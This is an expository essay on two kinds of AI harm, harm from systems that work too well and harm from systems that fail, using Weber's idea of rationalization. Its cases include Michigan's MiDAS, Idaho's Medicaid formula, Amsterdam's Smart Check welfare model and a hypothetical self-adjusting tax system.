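# Harms from AI that works too well and harms from AI that fails to work as advertised

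## The two kinds of harm and the claim that they differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems harm people in two broad ways. Some fail to do what their makers claim, as when a program sold to detect welfare fraud accuses honest claimants. Others cause harm while working as advertised, as when a program that tracks individuals accurately gives its operator power over them. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, argued that the two kinds of harm are distinct and call for different remedies. They drew on Max Weber, the German social theorist who described how calculation came to govern modern life.

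A year earlier David Karpf, who studies the history of predictions about the digital future, had drawn a similar distinction in an essay. He recalled a student who wanted to write a term paper on Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and public agencies. The student thought the company was evil, both because its software helped drones find targets abroad and helped police harass Black people at home, and because the software was bad and did far less than the marketing promised. Karpf wrote that combining the two complaints is a bit like complaining that a restaurant's food was inedible and the portions too small. He spent the semester asking the student whether Palantir did harm because its products worked, and so strengthened institutions that oppress people, or because they did not work, while their look of mathematical certainty shielded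 those institutions from scrutiny.

The joke is a little unfair to the student, because both complaints can be true. A company sells many products, and one that is good at finding targets may be bad at scheduling surgery. Even a single targeting system can help an army kill people it has no right to kill and, at other times, identify the wrong people. But Karpf's point still holds, because the two complaints need different proof. A critic who says that the software fails has to show how often it errs, and whether it errs more than the system it replaced, which Karpf treats as the minimum moral threshold. For that she needs access to data, independent audits, and industry standards backed by penalties. A critic who says that the software serves an immoral practice needs none of this, and a flawless audit would not answer her complaint. She has to show what the practice does to people and why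 it is wrong.

Palantir's answers to the two complaints also differ. Karpf expects the company to answer the moral complaint by arguing that if the United States is going to carry out drone strikes anyway, precise strikes are better than imprecise ones. That defence has some force if the number of strikes doesn't depend on what Palantir sells, but much less if precision makes strikes easier to order.

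Both complaints arise in Britain, where NHS England, which runs the English health service, gave a consortium led by Palantir a £330 million contract in 2023 to supply the Federated Data Platform. This software links hospital datasets so that staff can coordinate records, schedule procedures and shorten waiting lists. Geoghegan and Amin (2026), in *It's just a waste of time*, open their investigation with Palantir's work for US immigration enforcement, the Pentagon and the Israeli defence ministry, then ask whether the NHS software delivers its promised benefits. Adshead (2026), in *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove*, reports a finding by the campaign group Foxglove that around 30% of English hospitals using the scheduling tools carry out fewer procedures than before they adopted them.

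Foxglove's figure is the right type of evidence for a complaint about failure, but it is not yet strong evidence. It is consistent with about 70% of the hospitals doing as many procedures as before or more, and a before-and-after count cannot separate the software's effects from those of changes in staffing or budgets. A comparison with similar hospitals that never adopted the tools would be stronger evidence, but its result would have no bearing on immigration enforcement.

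In practice, the two complaints can reinforce each other. *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026) reports that officials warned that Palantir's political reputation would affect how readily hospitals took up its software. Objections to the company's other work may therefore be one cause of disappointing results in hospitals. Ministers reviewing the deal concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", which addresses neither complaint. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the contract will now run to 2029, with a new tender from late 2027.

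### A test for telling them apart

Failure harm is harm that would disappear if an AI system performed exactly as its makers or sellers claim and nothing else changed. Effectiveness harm is harm that would remain or grow under the same conditions.

Karpf distinguishes two "failure modes" of new technologies. In one, the technology works as intended but at a much larger scale, with unexpected results. In the other, it breaks down or works less well than its sellers advertise. His example of the first is the AirTag, a small Apple tracking device that people attach to things like keys so they can find them by phone. Once the tags were cheap and common, some men began to slip them into women's bags. Making the tag perfectly reliable would increase this harm, because it would also make the tag a better tool for stalking. Apple responded by adding friction. Phones now warn their owners when someone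 else's tag is travelling with them, but the warning only reaches people who own Apple products.

His example of harm from technology that fails to work as advertised is Theranos, which sold blood tests to the mass market using machines that did not work. Its leaders bet that time and money would make their promises true. If the machines had been accurate, patients would have received accurate results and the harm would have disappeared.

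People who apply the test don't have to believe the seller's boasts. They grant them for the sake of argument, to find out whether the objection depends on their being false. Karpf warns that critics who take a technology's powers for granted can slide into "criti-hype", criticism that repeats the seller's boasts in an alarmed voice. He also thinks that failure deserves more attention than it gets, which is a separate dispute.

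A single system can produce both kinds of harm. Mökander and Schroeder report that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, discriminated against minorities and breached the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights by linking personal data from several sources. If SyRI had flagged every fraudster and nobody else, any discrimination that consisted of false accusations would have ended, but the state would still have harmed innocent people's privacy by pooling their records.

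The test also requires a claim specific enough that one can suppose it is true. A seller who promises to identify fraudulent applications has made such a claim, because it defines what success would be. When a seller promises only vague "insights", a critic must first establish what the buyer expected the product to do.

### Weber on calculation and freedom

In the AirTag case, the wrongdoer is the man who hides the device in the bag. Mökander and Schroeder are interested in cases with no wrongdoer, where an office uses a system for its proper purpose and the system works, but something is still wrong. They draw on Weber (1864–1920) to explain how that can happen.

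Weber distinguished two ways of acting rationally. Instrumental rationality is choosing the most calculable and efficient means to a given end, without judging the end. Value rationality is acting on the conviction that something is right in itself, regardless of the consequences. A tax office that tests several wordings of a reminder letter to see which brings in the most money acts instrumentally. A citizen who pays because she believes she owes it to her neighbours acts from a value. The money may be the same in both cases, which is one reason the difference is easy to miss.

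Rationalization is Weber's name for the long process in which instrumental rationality replaces tradition, emotion and personal rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* describes it as a drive towards a world where one can "in principle, master all things by calculation". Examples include double-entry bookkeeping, factory discipline, and written legal codes that replaced rulings made at each judge's discretion. The process brings more knowledge of causes and effects, more impersonality, and more control over nature and people. Weber wrote that what is rational for one end may well be irrational from the standpoint of another, and he did not think the process led in one direction everywhere.

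In government, rationalization takes the form of bureaucracy. *Digital Weberianism* (Muellerleile and Robertson, 2018) reduces Weber's description of bureaucracy to three features: trained specialists in separate offices, a full set of written rules under a hierarchy that hears appeals, and control of information through files. People obey such an organisation because it follows the rules, whereas their ancestors obeyed custom or a gifted leader. Weber thought it was superior to older forms of administration in the way that machine production is superior to work done without machines. He also thought that bureaucracy came closer to perfection the more it excluded love, hatred and every other feeling that cannot be calculated. An official who works without anger or passion does not favour his cousin, but he also makes no exception for a widow whose case is unusual.

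Weber used the image of an "iron cage" near the end of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* for an order so efficient that nobody can escape it. The phrase is Talcott Parsons's translation; "a shell as hard as steel" is closer to the German. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Weber as deeply ambivalent, though readers often take the image for plain despair. On this reading, predictable institutions make people freer by letting them anticipate how the institutions will behave and pursue ends of their own choosing, but the same institutions also reduce people to cogs in a machine. Mökander and Schroeder are more optimistic than Weber and argue that a state bureaucracy that works well can leave people more room for their private lives.

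The two kinds of harm differ in how closely they are tied to benefits. A blood test that gives wrong results benefits only the person selling it. A bureaucracy's coldness, however, comes from the same feature as its fairness, so anyone who tries to remove the coldness puts the fairness at risk.

### Mökander and Schroeder's two claims

Mökander and Schroeder adopt a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets policy standards. It defines an AI system as a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Engineers use "objective" more narrowly, to mean the measurable quantity that a system is built to maximise or minimise. Humans set the objective in advance, and the machine looks for the means to achieve it, which is very close to Weber's idea of instrumental rationality. The OECD definition covers programs with hand-written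 rules as well as systems that learn from data, so the argument does not depend on any particular technique.

They grant that many systems fail to live up to the claims of their deployers (the organisations that use them on other people). But they also list problems in which, they write, AI systems work "too well" as tools of instrumental rationalization. One is the cold, impersonal treatment of the people a system makes decisions about, who get no hearing however accurate their scores are. Another is the quantification of social relationships, since better numbers give people a reason to rely on numbers more. A third is the centralisation of decisions and the standardisation of their criteria. If every office buys the same excellent model, whoever sets its criteria holds power that used to be spread among many officials. They also list the automation of cognitive work, which threatens analysts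 only if the software does their job well, and the shaping of preferences through nudges, which steer more people the better they work. Nudges are small changes in how a choice is presented that influence people without forbidding anything.

All of these pass the test for effectiveness harm if they are harms at all, but some may not be. Automated work can free people from drudgery, and many citizens would rather be subject to a standard rule than to an official's mood. Mökander and Schroeder take most of the items from other scholars and do not defend each one.

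They argue that the problems that arise when AI intensifies rationalization are distinct from those that arise when AI fails to work as advertised. They also argue that the two sets of problems call for different remedies, which are sometimes in tension.

The first claim is hard to deny if it means only that some harms would remain even if systems worked perfectly. The AirTag is enough to establish that. Mökander and Schroeder make the stronger claim that these harms have a common source in rationalization and will get worse as systems become more capable. The AirTag does not support this claim, since it involves a stalker rather than a bureaucracy. Supporting it would take cases in which an institution pursues an accepted goal by accurate means and still wrongs people.

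The second claim is more surprising. For failure harms, Mökander and Schroeder recommend what most of the field recommends: sounder software development, assessments of a system's wider impact, limits on its use, and independent audits. All of these increase control over the system. But they argue that more control can relieve the harms of rationalization and can also worsen them. In their view, this is because rationalization and the effort to make AI fair, transparent and accountable both assume that social processes can be calculated and that science can replace oppressive arrangements with a rule of reason.

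To certify a benefits system as fair, an auditor needs a numerical definition of fairness, detailed records on the claimants, and a procedure that does not vary between offices. These help her catch errors, but they also add to the measurement and standardisation that people object to when they say the system treats them as numbers. This tension comes from controls that work by measuring. A law that bans some use of AI is also a control, but it makes nothing more calculable. Mökander and Schroeder write only that such proposals "risk" making matters worse. For the harms that audits do not reach, they look to an argument among citizens about which criteria, motives and evidence may legitimately count in a decision.

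### Applying a policy and choosing one

Mökander and Schroeder separate two ways in which working systems rationalise government. In the first, a public body automates a task by having a machine apply a policy that humans have already settled, as when software grades essays or calculates tax returns. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called the people who used to do such work "street-level bureaucrats". They followed rules that in theory applied equally to everyone, but they always had some discretion over how, or whether, to apply a rule in a particular case. Automation removes much of that discretion.

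In the second use, a public body optimises a policy by naming the outcome it wants and having software search for the policy that best produces it. For example, a parliament that automates housing support decides that households below a certain income will receive a payment, and software checks each application against that limit. A parliament that optimises housing support asks for the lowest homelessness achievable within its budget, and software tries out income limits and payment levels, observes what families do, and revises the policy. A family that gets nothing under the first system can find the legislators who set the income limit, whereas under the second the legislators chose only the target and left the limit to the software.

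Mökander and Schroeder distinguish between using AI to automate tasks and using it to optimise policy because the two raise different problems. They warn against overstating the contrast, since both uses extend the same logic and an optimised policy may well rely on automated tasks. There has been plenty of debate about automation, especially where it fails, but little about optimisation that works as intended, which they examine through a thought experiment about a tax system that continually adjusts itself to reduce inequality.

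### What is new in the argument

Muellerleile and Robertson had already used Weber to interpret digital government. They argued against the view that open networks had dissolved the old hierarchies. They held that each part of Weber's bureaucracy has a digital successor: code for the rule, the algorithm for the procedure, the digital footprint for the file, and a "silicon web" for the iron cage. They put much of the blame on the spread of market thinking into politics, which they said subordinates social ends to technical means.

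In *Smart Technology and the Emergence of Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, Vogl, Seidelin and colleagues (2020) used documents, a survey and interviews to study how British local councils use predictive software and automated assistants. They found that adoption was at an early stage. They use "algorithmic bureaucracy" to describe offices where staff and algorithms deliver services together, and they sound hopeful that the tools might help councils cope with complexity while remaining fair and impartial.

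Mökander and Schroeder acknowledge both works and name two additions. The first is a worked example from a single domain, taxation. The second, which matters more, is an account of the value conflicts that AI rationalization produces and what they mean for research on fairness, accountability and transparency. The idea that AI continues bureaucracy by other means was already familiar by 2024. The new part is the inference that a government could adopt every remedy the auditors ask for and still have the Weberian problem, perhaps in a worse form.

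One finding from the British councils complicates the Weberian picture. Vogl and colleagues report that the people using these tools handle complexity with models that learn from new inputs and changing conditions, whereas an older office would have simplified the problem into a set procedure. Weber's bureaucracy made up for its coldness by being predictable, since people could read the rule and plan around it. A model that keeps changing can be just as impersonal and controlling while making it harder for people to plan, which would leave them worse off than under the bureaucracy Weber was ambivalent about.

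## How systems fail to do what is claimed, and whom that hurts

Mökander and Schroeder's account of rationalization concerns systems that work, but many systems in use do not. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars and regulators have been too ready to assume that AI systems work. Auditors of hiring software, for example, mostly check whether it selects enough applicants from protected groups. They rarely check whether its scores predict job performance, so a tool can pass such an audit even if it chooses applicants no better than chance.

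### Why functionality is hard to define

A system is functional if it does the job it was sold or deployed to do. Raji and colleagues considered three more precise definitions of functionality and found fault with each. The first, fitness for the product's intended use, is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. The second, living up to the vendor's claims, is incomplete because the vendor chooses the claims. A vendor that promises only to process benefit applications faster keeps that promise no matter how many it gets wrong. The third, meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the system, is too broad because people also expect privacy and respect, so a complaint about surveillance would count as a complaint about performance.

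If failure is measured against a vendor's claims, then the less the vendor promises, the less of the resulting harm counts as failure. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by basing the standard on the task, comparing the performance it needs with the performance developers can realistically achieve. Transcription software that makes some mistakes is good enough for voicemail, because the listener can usually work out the meaning, but not for a court record, where exact wording matters. Someone still has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, though, and a benefits agency may well accept more than claimants would.

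Raji and colleagues instead catalogued failures without first defining success. They started from a database of more than 800 AI controversies collected by journalists and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had presented the technology as AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. They then tagged each case by what had gone wrong, and merged and regrouped the tags into four families. The cases show how many different things can go wrong, but not how often AI fails or what share of its harms comes from failure, because the study left out every case that did not involve a failure.

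### Four families of failure

Some systems fail because the task is impossible. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a method for inferring criminality from a person's face. Critics replied that the only plausible link between a face and a criminal record is bias in whom society treats as criminal. Raji and colleagues admit that arguing a task is impossible is often hard in practice, because the argument can rest on contested philosophical or moral ground. Other tasks make sense, but developers lack the data to do them. Predicting where crimes will happen requires an accurate record of where they have happened, but police files contain only what victims reported or officers went looking for. The cancer centre MD Anderson cancelled its contracts for IBM's Watson software after spending $62 million, partly because the software could not reliably extract the order of treatments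 from doctors' fragmented notes.

Engineering failures occur when developers design or build a system badly, even though the task may be feasible. The British government relied on such a system after the BBC found in 2014 that some foreign students were paying others to sit their English exams. ETS, which ran the exams, used voice recognition to look for stand-ins and classed 97% of its 58,459 UK tests as suspicious, marking 58% "invalid" and 39% "questionable". The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check these results, began cancelling the visas of people whose tests were marked invalid.

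Experts for the two sides later put the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If that means the share of invalid marks that were wrong, there were between about 340 and 10,000 wrong marks, a range too wide to justify cancelling anyone's visa on the software's result alone. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, but only a fraction of those won by disproving the charge of cheating. Raji and colleagues call this a design failure because officials put far more effort into finding cheats than into protecting people who had not cheated. They concede that nobody knows whether the developers tuned the software with those priorities.

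Idaho's Medicaid formula failed because it was poorly executed. In 2011 the state set out to build a formula to limit how much help people with developmental and intellectual disabilities could receive through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. When recipients reported sudden and drastic cuts, the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the formula worked and was told only that it was a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose it. The developers had discarded two-thirds of their historical records because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense, then fitted the formula to the rest. Appeals did not catch the errors because reviewers felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question a result.

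Raji and colleagues count the lack of a working appeals process as a missing safety feature, which is also an engineering failure. Michigan's MiDAS, an automated system for handling unemployment claims, also failed. It produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and an initial state review found a 93% error rate, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* adds that the 93% applied to findings that no human had reviewed, and that the state had by then confirmed more than 20,000 false findings. The agency later raised its count to about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

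Michigan admitted that no human had checked the conclusions of MiDAS, its automated unemployment insurance system, and that it had imposed large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. One claimant, Brian Russell, a father of two, filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In January 2024 a court approved a settlement covering about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024), *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. To qualify, people had to have paid money or lost a tax refund without a chance to answer the accusation against them. Even a perfectly accurate MiDAS, run the same way, would have wronged people by taking their money without a hearing.

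A system can also pass its tests and fail after deployment, when conditions change or people use it in ways its designers did not plan for. US courts use the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whether to hold defendants before trial. Its developers based it on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some places that use the tool, the rate of repeat violent offending is less than a tenth of the rate in that data. A high score therefore indicates much less danger in those places than in the original data, and courts there detain too many people.

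The last family covers false or misleading claims. Some are deceptive. ScaleFactor, a start-up, told small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants, while dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work. Other claims are closer to optimism. In 2017, Epic, one of the largest US health-software companies, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, an independent study in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63, which meant its advantage over guessing was at most half of what Epic had claimed. Epic later stopped selling that version.

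The families overlap. Raji and colleagues discuss Epic's sepsis tool as a case of insufficient testing, while Wang and colleagues use it to illustrate the limits of prediction. The classification matters because better testing would have revealed the tool's weakness but would not have made sepsis easier to predict.

In most of these cases, the organisation that chose the system was not the one harmed by its mistakes. ScaleFactor's customers had bought a bad product and could go back to their accountants, but a jobless worker in Michigan had not chosen MiDAS and had no other unemployment agency to turn to. People affected by a system's outputs, whether or not they use it, often have no contract with the seller and little money for a lawyer. The organisation using the system may hardly notice the errors, and some errors even save it money.

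Raji and colleagues argue that a product that does not work is easier to judge because it should not be on the market at all, whereas people have to weigh a working product's harms against its benefits. This is right for ScaleFactor, but it is less clear for a system that does better than guessing and is still wrong about most of the people it flags for wrongdoing.

### When most of the people flagged are innocent

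Suppose that a benefits agency screens 100,000 claimants, of whom 1%, or 1,000 people, are committing fraud. Its software catches 90% of the fraud. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, is 5%. Both figures sound respectable, and the agency gets these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
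| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 people flagged, 4,950 (about 85%) are innocent. The software wrongly flags only a small share of honest people, but they outnumber fraudsters 99 to 1. Even if the software caught every fraudster, 83% of the people it flagged would still be innocent. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would help much more, but slightly over half would still be innocent. The share of people committing fraud, which statisticians call the base rate, matters as much as the quality of the software. If 10% of claimants were committing fraud, the original software would be wrong about only a third of the people it flagged.

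The seller could truthfully advertise this software as 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 people correctly, although a program that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.

Michigan's 93% is less surprising beside these figures. With the same 1% of fraud and the same 90% detection, a false positive rate of about 12% would produce it. Nobody has shown that MiDAS had those rates, and it may well have been far worse. But mediocre software can produce an error rate this high if fraud is rare and nobody checks the flags.

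A flag in this example raises the probability of fraud from 1% to about 15%, which may justify a quick look at the paperwork but cannot justify stopping a family's income. Whether the 4,950 wrong flags count as failure harm depends on which claim the software is judged against. If the seller disclosed both error rates, the software performs as promised. If the seller or the agency's managers claimed that it identifies fraudsters, it fails for most of the people it flags.

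### Tasks that better engineering may not rescue

A careful agency can deal with a low base rate by checking every flag, but Wang and colleagues argue that some systems have flaws that care and engineering cannot remove. They call these systems "predictive optimization", in which machine learning predicts a future outcome for an individual and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. A college does this if it uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. A college that admits everyone above a test score does not, and neither does one that trains software to imitate its admissions officers.

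"Against Predictive Optimization" draws on 387 reports, articles and web pages to identify 47 possible examples of algorithms that make decisions about people by predicting their future, and it examines eight important ones in detail. One is COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date. The others include tools for hiring, lending, life insurance and investigating families for child abuse. The paper tests seven objections against each of the eight.

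One objection is that a good prediction is not enough to decide what to do. A student may be very likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case tutoring would not keep her enrolled. The decision can also change the outcome. Setting high bail for a defendant who seems likely to reoffend can make him more likely to do so. In defense of predictive tools, Jon Kleinberg and others argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no such case among the applications they studied.

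Developers also have to predict something they can measure, which is often different from what they care about. Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests, and police arrest people more often in the neighbourhoods they patrol most. Wang and colleagues cite Optum's ImpactPro, which predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their healthcare needs. People with poor access to care cost less without being any healthier, so more accurate cost predictions would still understate their needs.

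Some crimes are committed on impulse and cannot be predicted from anything in a defendant's file. Researchers found that COMPAS, which had access to 137 pieces of information about each person, was no more accurate at predicting reoffending than people with little or no criminal-justice expertise, and that a simple formula using two pieces of information did nearly as well. This evidence predates the current generation of AI. Newer models may well get more out of the same files, but they cannot use facts that the files do not contain.

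The remaining objections concern data that do not match the people being scored, unequal errors between groups, the cost of giving people a real chance to contest a score, and the incentives a score creates. For example, a proposed system for allocating donor kidneys by predicted years of life gained would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get a transplant. Unequal errors between groups can be mathematically unavoidable. A score is calibrated if it means the same level of risk whichever group a person belongs to. When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect calibrated score cannot also have the same false positive rate for both.

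Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Their argument is strongest against the standard sales pitch, which promises accuracy, fairness and efficiency together. It is weaker as a general verdict, because they found concrete evidence for some combinations of flaw and system but only partial or circumstantial evidence for others, often because companies disclosed so little. Developers can address some of the objections by collecting local data or lowering a false positive rate, but no amount of data will settle which kind of fairness a court ought to prefer. The alternative to these systems is usually a human official or a crude rule, and nobody has counted the errors those make.

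### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

In 2019, Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, which caseworkers were doing by hand. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing, and an investigation could mean handing over bank records or receiving an unannounced visit at home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how officials consulted experts, tested for bias and took advice from the people the system would affect.

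The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They excluded gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone to find them was disproportionate. Part of that objection is about base rates, but the council also said that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, a concern that a more accurate model would not have addressed.

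The city tested the first version on real applications without consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the original model under several definitions of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
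|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and better on the last. Innocent non-Dutch applicants were far more likely to be flagged, although flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, reasoning that this would spread needless investigations evenly. Its developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

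The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in 2023. The model flagged more people than before instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that warranted investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

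Lighthouse Reports traces the excess of flags partly to the training data, in which more than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. Raising the score needed for a flag would have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain. With only 1,600 applications, some of it could be chance, and the project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing to find out. His superiors would have had to test the model on real applicants without being able to promise that it did not discriminate. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts says more generally that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

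Amsterdam's experience supports some of Wang and colleagues' objections better than others. It is good evidence that a model's behaviour can change when it is used on new applicants, and that making a model fairer on one measure can make it less fair on another. It is weak evidence that machines could not do the task, since the model found real problems about as well as the caseworkers did. When the pilot ended, the city went back to those caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, and nobody had tried to correct this bias systematically.

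Unlike Michigan's officials, Amsterdam measured its system's errors, compared them with those of its staff and stopped the pilot within months, before thousands of people could be accused. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last edited in September 2025, lists Smart Check as "out of use" but still gives as one of its advantages that it can judge better than a staff member which applications to investigate.

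### From inability to inconsistency

MiDAS, Idaho's formula and Smart Check each did one job. Companies now sell general-purpose models that write, calculate, program and interpret images, and the best of them do most tasks well. These models still fail, but their failures are harder to spot because a model that gets a question right today may get it wrong tomorrow.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how consistently AI models answer 544 questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers arranged the questions in families of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants, the average for those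 five fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given several chances, the same five could solve at least one question in every family, so they had the ability but did not always use it.

Much of the drop follows from simple probability. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time. The test also overstates how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five leading models had already got wrong. Even so, a buyer watching a demonstration sees something close to the model's accuracy on a single try, while an office that uses the model all day needs it to be right consistently.

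Vision accounts for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Models still can't do some visual tasks at all. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a visual perception test with 2,876 items, found 461 that none of the first eight models tested answered correctly in any of three runs. Counting was the weakest area, with accuracy ranging from 4.6% to 27.5%. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested, but other models beat it at abilities as basic as perceiving colour. An insurer that asks such a model to count the damaged tiles in a photograph may therefore get the wrong number.

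Inconsistency also makes it harder for affected people to prove that a system is flawed. Idaho's formula was wrong in a fixed way, so once the court had forced the state to disclose it, lawyers could show what was wrong with it for everyone. If an agency used a general-purpose model that judged 98% of 100,000 applications correctly, 2,000 would still be judged wrongly, and those errors might have nothing in common. An applicant who asked for the same check again might get the right answer, which would help her but give the next person no pattern to use as evidence.

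## A working system that pursues one goal: the tax-policy thought experiment

In a thought experiment, Mökander and Schroeder imagine a tax system that reliably does what voters asked of it, and they argue that it would still be troubling. A claimant can at least complain of a mistake when an inconsistent model judges them wrongly, but this system would give nobody grounds for that complaint. Mökander and Schroeder do not recommend such a system or offer a plan for building one.

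The thought experiment uses taxation because it is central to what a state does, because taxes change how people behave, and because incomes and payments are already numbers. In Sweden, most people can file a tax return with one click on a phone.

### How the imagined system works

The thought experiment starts in a country whose citizens broadly agree on reducing economic inequality. Mökander and Schroeder admit that such agreement is highly unlikely, but they assume it so that the only remaining question is which taxes would achieve the goal. Economic theory cannot settle this because it simplifies too much, and the results of policy experiments often do not carry over to other places and times. The government therefore turns to reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that have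 brought the highest rewards. The program has to balance trying new actions (exploration) against repeating those that have worked (exploitation).

The system's actions are tax policies. It applies a policy to the population, observes how people's incomes, wealth and behaviour change, and revises the policy. It never stops, because the best policy changes as society does. Since the system experiments on the same people it taxes, its results don't have to be generalised from one group to another, but every taxpayer becomes an experimental subject.

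Policymakers have to decide in advance what objective the software will pursue, which parts of the tax system it can change, and what data it can see.

The objective has to be measurable. A common measure of inequality is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person in a large population has all of it. The index is the sum of the income gaps between all pairs of people, divided by the average income times the square of the number of people. If four people earn £10,000, £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000, the gaps between the six pairs add up to £100,000 and the average income is £25,000, so the index is 100,000 ÷ (25,000 × 16), or 0.25. If the state took 20% of each income and shared the money out equally, the four would have £13,000, £21,000, £29,000 and £37,000, and the index would fall to 0.20, provided they all kept earning as much as before.

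The index would fall to 0 if all four ended up with £5,000, even though the poorest would have lost half her income. Mökander and Schroeder therefore want a constraint that stops the system from levelling everyone down. One candidate is the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off people as well off as possible. They expect a real objective to combine several measures of income and wealth. Their argument doesn't rely on a badly specified objective, which would be a separate problem.

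The system could adjust what the state taxes, the tax rates, the exemptions and the credits. Controlling more of these would give it more ways to reduce inequality. But reinforcement learning does not account for anything outside its objective and constraints, so Mökander and Schroeder advise limiting which of these the system can adjust, to reduce the chance of unintended harm.

The system would need data on people's incomes, wealth, attitudes and behaviour. National averages would not be enough, because the system has to learn how individuals and groups respond to particular policies. Every financial transaction would have to be digital and linked to a central national database. Even Sweden does not have this. Mökander and Schroeder also expect conflicts with privacy law like the one over SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system.

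### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) had already simulated part of this system in *The AI Economist*. In their small simulated world, workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for income. Each worker maximises a score that rises with money, though less with each additional coin, and falls with work. A program called the planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner maximises social welfare, which the researchers defined in one version as equality multiplied by productivity.

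The workers learn to do as well as they can under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes give the best result once the workers have responded. This makes training unstable, because each keeps adapting to the other. A tax may look excellent only because the workers have not yet found a way around it. The researchers therefore trained the system in stages, gradually introducing first the cost of working and then taxes. They made the early tax rates highly random so that the workers would learn to respond sensibly to many rates before the planner began to optimise them.

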